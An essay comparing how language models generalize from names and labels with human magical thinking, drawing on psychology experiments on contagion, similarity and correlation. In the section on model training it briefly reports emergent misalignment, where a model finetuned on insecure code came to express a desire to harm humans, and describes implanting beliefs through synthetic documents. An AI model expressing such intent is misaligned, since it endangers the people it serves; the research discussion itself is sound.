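# Do Language Models Generalize from Labels and Names the Way Magical Thinking Does?

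## What magical thinking is and what it means for a model to generalize

Magical thinking means treating things that resemble each other, or that were once in contact, as if they were causally connected. Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin describe a standard laboratory example in their chapter of Rosengren, Johnson and Harris's *Imagining the Impossible* (2000). Students watched sugar being poured into two clean bottles, then put a cyanide label on the bottle of their choice. Many then hesitated to taste the sugar from that bottle, though they knew it was sugar. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, also respond to labels. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told models their names, sometimes falsely, and the models' preferences mostly followed the name they were given.

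Neither the sugar nor the underlying model had changed. More strangely, training a model on one narrow topic can change how it acts on topics the training didn't cover. Whether any of this resembles the case of the bottle more than superficially is an open question, and asking it properly requires some terms from anthropology and machine learning.

### Frazer's two laws

The Scottish anthropologist James Frazer tried to reduce magical practices from around the world to two principles in *Sympathetic Magic*, a chapter of *The Golden Bough*, which was first published in 1890. Under the law of similarity, like produces like, so an image or label acts like the thing it stands for. An example is sticking pins in a doll to hurt the person it represents. Under the law of contagion, things that were once in contact continue to share properties after they separate, which is why someone might burn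 an enemy's hair to make the enemy ill. Practitioners often combine the two. *A cognitive account of manipulative sympathetic magic* (Hong, 2022) cites a Malay example from Frazer's collection, in which the practitioner works a victim's nails and hair into a wax figure of the victim and then scorches the figure.

Frazer attributed both laws to a mistake about the association of ideas. The magician associates two things in his mind because they look alike or have been side by side, and concludes that they are connected in the world. Frazer also ranked magic as the lowest stage in a progression through religion to science. Anthropologists have largely rejected this ranking, but they still use the laws.

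Hong is more sympathetic to the magician, because things that are alike tend to change together. Plants of one species grow with the same seasons, and animals of one kind catch the same diseases. Hong therefore states the law of similarity in terms of covariance, the degree to which two quantities rise and fall together. Under this law, the more alike two objects are, the more changes in one covary with changes in the other. This is often true as a correlation in nature. The mistake is to read it as causation and expect that whatever happens to a doll will happen to the man it resembles.

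Nemeroff and Rozin argue that animals must treat similar things as the same to survive, because the same thing rarely looks exactly the same twice. They add that this habit gets people into trouble because people fill their surroundings with words, pictures and symbols, which stand for things without having their properties. A language model's input consists almost entirely of such representations.

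### Names that carry properties

A label is an odd sort of likeness, since the word "cyanide" does not look like cyanide. A term that fits labels better is nominal realism, which means treating a name as if it carried the properties of what it names. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used the term for a tendency he found in children when he questioned them about names for *The Child's Conception of the World*. He asked them where the sun's name is, whether the sun existed before it had a name, and whether people could have called the sun "moon" and the moon "sun".

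Five- and six-year-olds tended to tell Piaget that you learn the sun's name by looking at the sun. Seven- and eight-year-olds thought that God or the first men had made the name along with the thing. At nine or ten, children began to place names in people's heads and accept that the sun and moon could swap names, but until eleven or twelve they still felt that the sun's name somehow suited it. Fert, aged seven, rejected the swap "because the sun makes it warm and the moon gives light." A boy of nine and a half knew enough German to accept that a chair could also be a *Stuhl*, but he still rejected the swap because the sun could not become smaller.

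*Piaget's Nominal Realism From a Linguistic Point of View* disputes Piaget's view that nominal realism marks a period of childhood, and treats it as a matter of how words refer. A bigger problem for the comparison with models is that the students with the bottles were not nominal realists by Piaget's test, since they could have told him that the label was arbitrary. Nemeroff and Rozin still use his term for them because they hold that magical responses range in explicitness from a vague "as if" feeling to a doctrine that a whole culture teaches. This broader use lets us ask whether a model's behaviour fits the pattern without first settling whether the model believes anything.

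Psychologists do not agree on how much "magical thinking" covers, and in psychiatry it usually means something other than Frazer's laws. Eddy (2026), in *The many manifestations of magical thinking*, reviewed 191 studies under a definition built around beliefs that thoughts or actions can influence events in unrealistic ways. The most common measure, used in 101 of the studies, was a questionnaire on thought-action fusion, which includes the belief that thinking about an event makes it more likely to happen. Someone could presumably score high on that questionnaire and still drink from the bottle labeled cyanide without hesitation. According to *The Uncanny*, different researchers have classified belief in witches as paranormal, supernatural, magical or superstitious. Nemeroff and Rozin consider the possibility that "magic" is a collection of unrelated leftovers rather than a real category,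 but they settle on Frazer's laws as its clearest core. The comparison with language models needs only that core, so finding that a model followed the law of similarity would tell us nothing about other beliefs called magical, such as telepathy.

### How a language model gets its character

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first phase of training, it learns to predict a very large body of text, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. After training on enough text of this kind, a model can write in the voice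 of many kinds of people, and of fictional robots.

A pretrained model will continue more or less any document, so developers finetune it to act as an assistant. Finetuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically dialogues between a user and an "Assistant." Some finetuning gives the model replies to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training uses a score, called the reward, to strengthen whatever produced the good ones. Developers can also use a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation that tells the model who it is or how to behave. The system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it stops having an effect when someone deletes it.

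A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour in a model that can be described briefly, such as "patient tutor" or "careless programmer." OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes personas as types of people that models learn to act like from their training content. The default persona is the helpful assistant that a trained model plays unless prompted otherwise. Marks and colleagues argue that finetuning mostly selects and refines this character from the many learned in pretraining. They are unsure how complete that account is, and one can use the word "persona" without accepting it.

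A model generalizes when what it learned from some inputs affects what it does with others. Developers depend on this, since a model that could answer only the questions in its training set would be useless. But no one specifies how broadly a model should apply each thing it learns, and it applies some things very broadly. In the best-known case, which Marks and colleagues also discuss, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it began to express a desire to harm humans. This is called emergent misalignment, which means broadly harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow kind of bad example. The model had acquired a disposition, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, from examples of bad code.

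### Where the label sits

A label can reach a model by three routes, and experiments that use different routes are not automatically about the same thing.

The simplest way for a name to affect a model is through the prompt. For example, a system prompt might begin "You are ChatGPT." This doesn't train the model, so any effect the name has comes from associations the model learned in earlier training.

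A label can also appear in finetuning examples, where it marks the conditions under which the model learned something. One such label was the system prompt for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which asked for a playful, wise and unapologetically nerdy mentor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward meant to encourage this style also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The habit appeared mostly in Nerdy conversations, which made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. But OpenAI found that, over the course of training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, even though they were rewarded only with the prompt.

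Some of that spread may be copying. OpenAI says that the model's own goblin-filled answers were fed back into later training data, and it found many of them in the data for its next model. The goblins are still a good example of a model applying a lesson beyond the label it was taught under, but the possible copying makes them a poor measure of how much this happens in general.

Finally, a model can learn a behaviour from documents that describe the model, without seeing any demonstrations of the behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German." They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin to an ordinary English question about the weather. The prompt did not mention German, and the training text contained no examples of Pangolin speaking it. A model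 that replies in German shows out-of-context generalization, which means it acts on something it learned in training that is not in the prompt.

The result was less automatic than later summaries suggest. When Berglund and colleagues repeated each description verbatim, the models failed, with accuracy around zero. They succeeded once the training set held about 300 paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better. A harder version named only Pangolin's fictitious maker, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, and it succeeded only partially.

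*Social Priors* (2026) describes finetuning on synthetic documents as a standard way to implant beliefs in models, including beliefs about their own training and about how AI systems behave. This approach also seems to work during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. A label as general as "AI" could be enough to produce them.

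One recent experiment falls between examples and documents. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned models to write stories in which one type of character had a quirk, such as bringing up bees, and then checked whether the assistant brought up bees in ordinary conversation. The quirk was deliberately pointless so that, if it turned up, it could only have come from the stories. The paper found that assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble. No sentence has to tell the model that it is one of these characters, because resemblance connects the model to them as a label does in other cases.

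### What the comparison has to decide

When a label changes a model's behavior, does the change depend on what the label resembles, what it is good evidence for, or how training happened to alter the weights?

Most of the time these cannot be told apart because, as Hong notes, things that look alike usually are alike. A bottle marked "poison" usually holds poison, and code full of security holes tends to come from someone careless or hostile. The useful cases are the unusual ones where a label suggests something but everyone involved has reason to ignore it. Even then, the bottle and the prompt differ in two ways. The label the model reads is about itself rather than a separate object. The student also watched the sugar go into the bottle, whereas a model that reads its name in a system prompt may have no other information about what it is. In that case, going along with the label is not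 a mistake.

The view closest to magical thinking proper is that models mistake resemblance for probability. If this is right, a label should keep much of its effect after the context has shown it to be uninformative, and a closer resemblance should have a bigger effect even when the evidence is no better. People did something similar with the bottles, where a label reading "not sodium cyanide, not poison" still put them off.

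A rival view is that models make reasonable inferences about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, of any training example, what sort of character would give this reply to this request. If training works roughly this way, a label should have less effect when something else explains the behaviour. They point to inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour spreads less afterwards. If a user asked for insecure code, writing it is little evidence of the writer's character.

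A trained behaviour may also spread without any belief or inference. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the change stays where the reward was. OpenAI explains its goblins this way. In a sense this is always true, because training acts only through the weights, but the view also claims that there is nothing more to explain. It predicts that spread will depend on details of the training, such as how varied the examples were, what other training pulled in the opposite direction, and which weights two behaviours happen to share. It also allows for links between behaviours that neither resemble each other nor count as evidence for each other. It explains less about the effect of a bare name in a prompt, since no weights change there and any explanation has to rely on habits from earlier training.

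Four kinds of experiment can distinguish between these views. The first changes a model's name and nothing else. The second measures what predicts how far a trained trait spreads. The third tests whether context or correct information makes the effect go away. The fourth tests for Frazer's other law, contagion, by training one model on another's output and checking whether a trait passes between them when nothing in that output resembles it.

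## How people respond to labels, likeness and contact in experiments

Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, looked for Frazer's two laws of magic among American undergraduates and found a good deal of evidence for them in all 50 people they studied. Their experiments used the sugar bottles, food shaped like something disgusting, and juice that had touched an insect.

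### Fudge, juice and sugar

Experimenters gave students a square of good chocolate fudge to eat, then set out two more pieces of the same fudge. One was shaped like a disc or muffin and the other like "a surprisingly realistic piece of dog feces," a description the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler (2007) quotes in *Alief and Belief*. Most students preferred the ordinary shape. Many were also far less willing to hold rubber vomit in their mouths than to hold a clean new rubber sink stopper there. Students threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked than at photographs of people they disliked.

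Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007), in *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, argue that methodological problems in the fudge test made its result hard to interpret. They showed 105 people photographs of edible, inedible and disgusting things, and of mixtures such as chocolate shaped like faeces. People rated how disgusting each object was in general and as possible food. As the paper's title indicates, the food context substantially changed people's disgust, so people in the fudge test may have reacted to the prospect of eating the fudge as well as to its shape.

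To test contagion, the experimenters dropped a dead, sterilized cockroach into a glass of the student's favourite juice and then removed it. Students became strongly averse to the juice. Improbable Research's *Understanding Stigma with a ‘Dogfood Sandwich’* (2013) quotes an average drop of more than 100 points in the juice's rating for this kind of test. Rozin's group often had people rate their feelings from −100 (the worst they could imagine) to +100 (the best). If the figure refers to that scale, the rating fell by more than half the available range. Sterilizing the cockroach removes the risk of disease, but people may still have other reasons to object to the juice.

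The sugar bottles are a better test than either of these. The cyanide label had never touched any cyanide, and it gave the students no information, since they had put it on the bottle themselves. The experimenter stirred powder from each bottle into a separate glass of water, asked the students to rate how willing they were to take a sip from each, and then asked them to do it. Many hesitated, but they admitted that the feeling was unfounded, and they would presumably have refused to drink if they had believed that a glass contained cyanide.

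### A label reading "not poison"

In the next version, from Rozin, Markwith and Ross's *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* (1990), the off-putting label was true. One label read "sucrose, table sugar" and the other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison," with a red skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not." As before, the students knew that both bottles held sugar and chose which label went on each. The experimenter then added half a spoonful from each bottle to a separate cup of unsweetened Kool-Aid. Students were still reluctant to drink from the "not poison" cup, although Gendler reports that the effect was somewhat weaker than in the original study.

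Rozin, Markwith and Ross concluded that this type of magical thinking seems to ignore negatives. That is a little too strong, because the weaker effect suggests that the word "not" had some effect. The word also had a lot to counteract, including a picture of a skull. Someone who found a bottle of sugar labeled "not poison" in a kitchen would have good reason to wonder why anyone had thought the label necessary. The students had no such reason, because they had put the label there themselves, but they may have carried over a suspicion that is usually useful.

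Gendler uses the result to argue for a mental state she calls alief. An alief is a cluster of associated thoughts, feelings and impulses to act that a person's surroundings or thoughts can set off, whatever the person believes. The student believes the bottle contains sugar but alieves something like "cyanide, dangerous, avoid." Gendler's other examples include people who feel dizzy on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon even though they know it is safe, and people who hurry because of a watch they set five minutes fast themselves.

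Gendler considers several simpler explanations. Uncertainty about the bottle's contents doesn't explain the students' hesitation, since they would say it was sugar if asked and would bet on it. Another explanation is that they imagine poison and this affects what they do, but the second label invites them to imagine that there is *no* poison. Imagining the absence of poison may require imagining poison first, but Gendler finds it implausible that an image the student has already rejected could control her behaviour. Her answer isn't decisive, because an image may linger after someone rejects it, and a lingering image that makes someone hesitate is not very different from an alief. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has also offered a reinterpretation of these results that doesn't rely on a belief in magic.

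An experiment could test one consequence of Gendler's view. Aliefs follow associations, so two phrases can trigger different aliefs even in someone who knows that they amount to the same thing. Her example is "not poison" and "safe to consume." If she is right, a bottle of sugar labeled "not poison" should put people off more than a bottle of the same sugar labeled "safe to consume." If labels affected people only by informing them, there should be little difference. The same comparison would be easy to run on a language model.

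### What contagion depends on

Rozin, Nemeroff and others later studied contagion in more detail, often by asking people how they would feel about wearing a sweater that had been washed since someone else wore it. The previous wearer was often a person with AIDS, a disease the researchers chose because people's reactions to it mixed fear of infection with moral judgment. Nemeroff and Rozin summarize the results in their chapter for the book edited by Rosengren and colleagues.

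People rated a sweater much lower if someone with AIDS had worn it for a day than if that person had owned it but never worn it. The amount of contact mattered less than whether there was any, since five minutes of wear was enough to make the sweater significantly less desirable. People also said they would feel as bad about a single live AIDS virus entering their body as about a million. The effect also faded little over time. When people rated sweaters last worn between a day and a year ago, 54% rated them all the same, and 92% of the overall effect remained after a year.

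Contact with a bad person also had a stronger effect than contact with a good one. Virtually everyone reacted against objects that had been in contact with an unsavoury or disliked person, but only about a third valued an object more because someone good or beloved had touched it. This was true even when people could choose the good person themselves.

Much of this would be sensible if people were worried about infection. A single virus can multiply, so a small dose deserves nearly as much caution as a large one. Nemeroff and Rozin suggest that contagious thinking may have originally been about disease, and that it may be adaptive for similar reasons to react more strongly to bad sources than to good ones. The harm of catching a fatal disease from a stranger would outweigh almost any benefit you could catch.

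Contagion resists washing mainly when it comes from a person's character, and infection does not explain that resistance. Nemeroff and Rozin interviewed 36 people about how they would feel about a sweater after various attempts to purify it, such as sterilizing it, unravelling it or, if it had been Hitler's, having Mother Teresa wear it. When the source was an illness or dog faeces, people on average responded as if the sweater carried a physical residue that washing could remove. When the source was an enemy, a lover or an evil person, washing had much less effect, and contact with someone of the opposite character worked best.

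This pattern is only an average. About two-thirds of the participants drew this distinction between illness and character, while a sixth treated every kind of contagion as spiritual and another sixth treated every kind as physical. Anyone comparing models with people would therefore have to specify which of these groups they mean.

### Contagion without contact

Later experiments found similar effects for objects that had not touched anything contaminating. Kim and Kim (2011), in *A proximity effect in adults’ contamination intuitions*, told 30 students about three coworkers. One was torturing and killing people inside an abandoned building, another was resting outside it, unaware of what was happening, and the third was driving to work some distance away. The students then rated how they would feel about wearing each coworker's thoroughly washed sweater. A second story involved apples on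 a plane where one passenger had vomited into a bag.

Across the two stories, ratings on a scale from −100 to +100 averaged about −61 for objects belonging to the person at the scene, −16 for the nearby coworker's objects and +17 for the distant coworker's. Ten other students, asked separately, all agreed that nothing from the murder or the vomit could have reached either coworker's objects.

Kim and Kim then repeated the study with 40 new students and told them before every rating that no contaminating particles had ever touched the object. The gap between ratings of near and far objects fell from 32 points to 16, and the near objects now got a mildly positive rating. The information seems to have weakened the effect without removing it, although the difference between the two studies fell just short of statistical significance. Contact still mattered more than nearness, since the objects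 from the scene itself averaged −45.

Answers to questions about a holiday apartment suggest that whether contact matters depends on what people are worried about catching. Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007), in *Head versus heart*, asked students to imagine renting an apartment in Aspen. Of those who rated their satisfaction with it, 69% marked it down if a convicted murderer had rented it for a week two months earlier. The same percentage marked it down if the murderer owned it as an investment and had never been inside. When the other person was a man dying of tuberculosis, 75% marked the apartment down if he had stayed there, but only 18% did if he had owned it without visiting. Each group had fewer than 40 students, but the contrast is large.

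*Contamination without contact* (Stavrova, Newman and colleagues, 2016) reports that people think an object takes on something of the person who designed it, even if the designer never touched it. Stavrova and colleagues found that people thought actual properties had transferred, as they do in ordinary contagion, but that disgust played a smaller role than in ordinary contagion.

These results make it harder to say what the law of contagion is. If owning an apartment or designing an object is enough to produce the effect, some of what looks like contagion may be a simpler association between a thing and a person. The same problem would arise if a language model picked up a trait from text associated with that trait.

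### Effects on the previous owner

When the Malay practitioner scorched the wax figure, the harm was supposed to pass from the nails and hair to the person they came from. Psychologists call this backward contagion. In the usual kind of contagion, the person affects whoever gets the object next.

Rozin, Dunn and Fedotova (2018), in *Reversing the causal arrow*, asked 206 American adults how comfortable they would be if a convicted rapist or a personal enemy got something of theirs, such as hair, donated blood, a travel diary or a signature. On a scale where 0 meant extremely uncomfortable and 50 meant neutral, 91% of respondents averaged below 50 across the 20 scenarios. The average score was 9.5 for the scenario in which a rapist kept the respondent's hair and knew whose it was.

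But much of this discomfort may have nothing to do with magic. Scores fell by about 21 points when the recipient knew the respondent's name, and people can reasonably not want a rapist to know their name. A photocopied signature caused as much discomfort as an original, even though the respondent had never touched the copy. People were much less uncomfortable if the recipient burned the signature than if he kept it. These Americans seem to have regarded burning as a way of getting rid of the signature, although on the traditional view it is one of the most harmful things an enemy can do with part of you.

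These explanations don't account for all the results. People disliked the idea of a rapist keeping their hair even when he didn't know whose it was, with an average score of 29. In a second study by Rozin and colleagues, none of the recipients knew the source, and people were still uncomfortable with a murderer displaying their fingernail clippings on a shelf. They were about neutral if he burned them. These results are weaker evidence for magical thinking than the sugar bottle results, because people have many ordinary reasons to find such situations unpleasant.

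### Answering in money

People who know their reaction is silly might drop it when more is at stake. *Head versus heart* tested this with questions about a new sweater. In one case, a convicted murderer had worn it for a day. In the other, nobody had worn it, but someone had printed "CONVICTED MURDERER" on the label inside the neck. Both sweaters were then washed thoroughly. Respondents imagined wearing each one for three hours, alone in their room.

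Some people rated how they would feel wearing the sweater, from −100 to +100. Others said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it, and a third group said which of two sweaters they would rather wear or that they were indifferent. The respondents were psychology students at the University of Pennsylvania and people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia, who got a candy bar for taking part. The table gives the percentage who showed any magical effect, meaning that they rated the sweater below neutral, offered money to avoid it or preferred the other one.

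| Respondents | Sweater | Rating | Preference | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, January 1994 | Worn by murderer | 82% | not asked | 48% |
| Students, January 1994 | "Murderer" label | 67% | not asked | 41% |
| Students, March 1994 | Worn by murderer | 77% | 89% | 43% |
| Students, March 1994 | "Murderer" label | 70% | 64% | 45% |
| Jurors, 2002 | Worn by murderer | 83% | 87% | 34% |
| Jurors, 2002 | "Murderer" label | 76% | 85% | 31% |

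The effect was much smaller when people answered in money than when they gave ratings, but between a third and a half of respondents would still have paid to avoid a clean sweater. The same pattern appeared within individuals when 32 students gave ratings and money answers two months apart. In 20 of their 64 pairs of answers, only one answer showed an effect, and in 19 of those 20 it was the rating.

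Rozin and colleagues conclude that "money makes the mind less magical," but their own discussion allows for a less flattering interpretation. Someone who won't pay a cent to avoid wearing a sweater may still dislike wearing it, and refusing to pay even a trivial sum to avoid an unpleasant experience isn't obviously rational. People may have a rule against spending money on feelings they consider foolish. If so, asking about money changed what people were prepared to act on, but not how they felt. All the choices in this study were hypothetical, and even real stakes don't always prevent errors in reasoning. Rozin and colleagues cite an unpublished study in which people who could explain the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a run of heads makes tails more likely, still bet as if it were true.

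Nemeroff and Rozin report a similar split between what people feel and how likely they think something is. In one study, people's sense of guilt explained more of their worry about contracting AIDS than their risky behaviour and knowledge of the disease combined, but it was a much weaker predictor of how likely they thought they were to contract it. In another, people imagined brief contact with a lover, an enemy or a stranger who had the flu. They thought they were equally likely to catch it from all three, but expected the enemy's germs to make them sickest.

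Nemeroff and Rozin explain this as a conflict between head and heart. The flu study doesn't fit that neatly, because how sick you get is as much a question of fact as whether you get sick. Still, at least for disease, people's explicit probability estimates seem to have been less magical than their other responses, so a researcher who only asked a model for probabilities might miss the kind of effect found with the bottles. For personality, though, the anthropologist Richard Shweder has argued that people confuse likeness with likelihood.

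### When a label is good evidence

A name in a system prompt describes the model itself, so experiments in which people judge someone's character from a description are in some ways a closer comparison than experiments with bottles and sweaters. Nemeroff and Rozin had students read about the Chandorans, an invented island people who hunted marine turtles and wild boar. Some students read that the Chandorans ate the turtles and hunted boar only for their tusks, while others read that they ate the boar and hunted turtles only for their shells. Students who read about boar-eaters rated the average Chandoran as more like a boar than the other students did, on adjectives such as "hairy" and "aggressive." The effects were small, and few of the students would have admitted to believing that people turn into what they eat.

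Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman (1999) tested whether describing a person with a noun rather than a verb changes what children expect of that person. They told five- and seven-year-olds about a girl called Rose who ate a lot of carrots. They then told some of the children that she was "a carrot-eater" and others that she ate carrots whenever she could. The children who heard the noun expected the habit to be more stable over time and in different circumstances.

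Both descriptions are about the same habit, but a child can still learn something from the speaker's decision to use a noun. Nouns for people usually pick out something lasting. We call someone a smoker if she smokes regularly, not if she had one cigarette at a party. The children knew nothing else about Rose, so a child who had noticed this pattern could reasonably assume that the adult describing her knew more and had chosen the word accordingly. That inference could look like nominal realism, in which the children would be treating the word as if it fixed Rose's nature.

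This is the main difference from the sugar bottles. The student who stuck on the cyanide label knew that it had nothing to do with what was in the bottle. The carrot experiment would be more like the bottle experiment if the child drew the noun from a hat. If the child still expected Rose to go on eating carrots because the slip said "carrot-eater," that would be much better evidence of magical thinking. Most system prompts are like the original carrot experiment, since a developer has usually chosen the model's name for a reason.

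### What a parallel in models would need to show

The human experiments suggest several things to look for in a model:

- The label still affects the model's behaviour after the context has established that it is uninformative, for example because someone assigned it by tossing a coin.
- When asked directly, the model can explain that the label is uninformative. A model that simply believes a false label is more like someone who has picked up the wrong bottle.
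- Denying the label removes only part of its effect, and two denials with the same meaning can have different effects if their words have different associations.
- The effect is stronger in what the model chooses or writes than in its explicit estimates of probability, and it shrinks when acting on the label has a cost.
- For contagion, a trait passes through contact when no resemblance or association could explain it. A small amount of contact is enough, later attempts to remove the trait often fail, and bad traits pass more easily than good ones.

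## The view that models mistake likeness for likelihood

People in Nemeroff and Rozin's flu study kept their feelings about an enemy out of their estimates of how likely they were to catch the virus. Richard Shweder thought that people don't keep likelihood separate in this way when they judge character. In a 1977 paper, he argued that adults decide which personality traits go together mainly by how similar their meanings are, and pay little attention to which traits they have seen in the same people. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, quote his claim that the average person "confuses propositions about likeness with propositions about co-occurrence likelihood."

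Shweder called mistaking likeness for likelihood magical thinking, and he meant the comparison seriously. In his examples, the Azande of central Africa treated ringworm with fowl droppings and epilepsy with monkey skulls because each remedy resembled the disease in some way. On his account, someone who assumes that a talkative man is also loud may be making the same mistake.

This version of magical thinking fits language models better than the cyanide-label example does, because it requires only a bad estimate of which things go together, not disgust or hesitation about drinking. Pretraining mostly teaches a model to estimate which things go together.

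### A symptom that predicts nothing

Shweder blamed the mistake on normal adults having no concept of correlation. An earlier study of nurses, Smedslund (1963), had pointed to the same conclusion. Smedslund gave 28 nurses a pack of 100 cards, each recording whether a patient had a certain symptom and whether the patient had a certain illness. The nurses could rearrange the cards and take notes. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen gives the counts in his chapter of *Respect for Thought*, edited by Lindstad, Stänicke and Valsiner (2020).

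| | Symptom | No symptom | Share with the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 37 | 33 | 53% |
| No illness | 17 | 13 | 57% |

Comparing the two percentages in the last column shows whether the symptom is useful in diagnosis. The symptom was slightly more common among patients who didn't have the illness, so it was useless. Yet 24 of the 28 nurses thought the symptom and the illness were related. Two saw no relationship and two gave up.

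The nurses typically pointed to the 37 patients who had both the illness and the symptom. That is the largest number in the table, but only because the illness and the symptom were both common. Of the 100 patients, 70 had the illness and 54 had the symptom. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 38 patients to have both (0.70 × 0.54 × 100).

The same arithmetic applies to personality. Suppose that 70 of your 100 acquaintances are friendly, 54 are generous and 37 are both. You can probably think of plenty of friendly, generous people, so the two traits seem to go together. But 53% of your friendly acquaintances are generous, compared with 57% of the unfriendly ones. Few people notice this, because it requires thinking about the people who are generous but unfriendly.

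Smedslund's result is of limited use to Shweder because the symptom and the illness were just letters, so neither resembled the other. The study shows only that people neglect three of the four numbers. Loren Chapman's 1967 work, which Teigen also describes, fills this gap. Chapman showed people pairs of words and found that they overestimated how often two words had appeared together if the words were related in meaning. Clinicians and lay people also saw links between certain signs in psychological tests and certain diagnoses when the data contained no such links, because they already associated the signs with the diagnoses.

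Adults may still have the concept of correlation. Beyth-Marom (1982), in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, points out that Smedslund had asked whether the symptom was one to "pay attention to" in diagnosing the illness, which directs people to the patients who had both. She asked 273 volunteers what it means to report a strong relationship between two things, and only about one in eight chose the correct definition. But the wrong answers depended on the wording. When the question was about a symptom and a disease, which an animal either has or lacks, about a third chose definitions that ignored the healthy animals. When it was about light or dark skin in hot or cold places, fewer than 6% made the equivalent mistake.

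Teigen also describes a 1998 attempt to replicate Smedslund's other experiment. Participants could tell positive correlations from negative ones, but they tended to see a weak link where there was none, particularly if the illness was common. So Shweder overstated his case. Adults have some idea of correlation, but they are biased toward seeing links, and Chapman's results suggest that similarity in meaning strengthens this bias.

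### Loud boys and talkative boys

In 1931 the psychologist Theodore Newcomb published a study of boys at a summer camp. Observers recorded the boys' behavior as it happened and rated the boys afterwards. Romer and Revelle reprint some of the results for 30 boys. The correlation between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and spending a lot of time talking at the table was .08 in the records and .92 in the later ratings, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

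Shweder and Roy D'Andrade reviewed seven studies of this kind in 1979. For each one, they compared how behaviours went together in the on-the-spot records, how they went together in ratings from memory, and how similar people judged the words for them to be. The ratings from memory had an average correlation of .75 with the similarity of the words, but only about .25 with the records. The records correlated with the similarity of the words at .26. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that people who can't remember what they saw fill in the pattern from the meanings of words. This would be a problem for psychology because, as Semin and Greenslade note, models of personality rest largely on ratings, questionnaires and interviews.

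One objection is that trait words may be similar in meaning because the traits occur together. People have had a long time to notice which kinds of behaviour come from the same person, and their language may reflect what they noticed. Judging by meaning would then be a reasonable shortcut, just as Hong thinks resemblance is usually a fair guide to what changes together. But in that case the on-the-spot records should also have matched the similarities in meaning, and they barely did. The dispute therefore depends on whether those records were reliable.

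Block, Weiss and Thorne (1979) objected that the way researchers define behaviours can alter the correlations between them, and that counting acts isn't enough to measure a complex psychological trait. Shweder and D'Andrade replied that this was "true but beside the point." They wanted to know whether memory distorts, not to design a personality test, so they needed something simple and countable to compare memory with.

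That reply fails if the counting produced the mismatch, as Romer and Revelle argue. Observers in such studies usually give each act a single label. An act recorded as "advises" can't also count as "suggests," so two nearly identical behaviours will appear unrelated. In the extreme case, an observer who uses eight labels once each will produce a correlation of −1/7 between any two of them, regardless of what they mean. Ratings from memory avoid this problem because the rater scores every person on every trait.

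Romer and Revelle tested the idea on eight graduate students, who read 32 sentences such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting." Four students chose one of eight traits for each sentence, and the other four rated each sentence on all eight. Everyone then rated Rick and the other characters from memory. For the students who had chosen one trait per sentence, the pattern of correlations in their first answers matched the pattern in their memories only moderately, at .45. For those who had rated every trait, the match was .91, and Shweder's effect disappeared.

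This is a serious problem for Shweder's evidence, even with so few students. But it doesn't show that the traits really go together, because Rick is fictional. The sentences described him in trait words, so judging how dominant a self-confident person is meant judging words. Romer and Revelle would say that all observation is like this, since nobody can record an act without deciding what to call it, and they see nothing magical in that. But if they are right, likeness in meaning affects the records before memory can distort them. That would make the confusion Shweder describes harder to detect, and it gives no reason to think that people are free of it.

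### Words that leak

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver." *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in a prompt shifts the output toward related meanings. The same model gave eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who liked koalas, and chocolate covered in ants as that of a man who liked ants.

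To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left out the irrelevant word. The control for the "koalas" prompt was "His favorite food is." They used software to score how close in meaning each answer was to the irrelevant word. A pair counted as 1 if the answer to the full prompt was closer, 0 if the control answer was closer, and one half if they tied. The Leak-Rate is the average of these scores, and a model that didn't leak should get 50%.

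All 13 models they tested, from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama families, were well above that. Their Leak-Rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and on which of three similarity measures they used. If a fraction *p* of answers leaked and the rest could go either way, the Leak-Rate would be *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so a Leak-Rate of 75% would correspond to leakage in about half of the answers, not three-quarters.

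Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also found leakage when they compared answers from one of the Llama models. Their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, a little below the software's 71% to 77%. GPT-4o also leaked in Chinese and Hebrew, and in prompts that began in one of those languages and ended in English.

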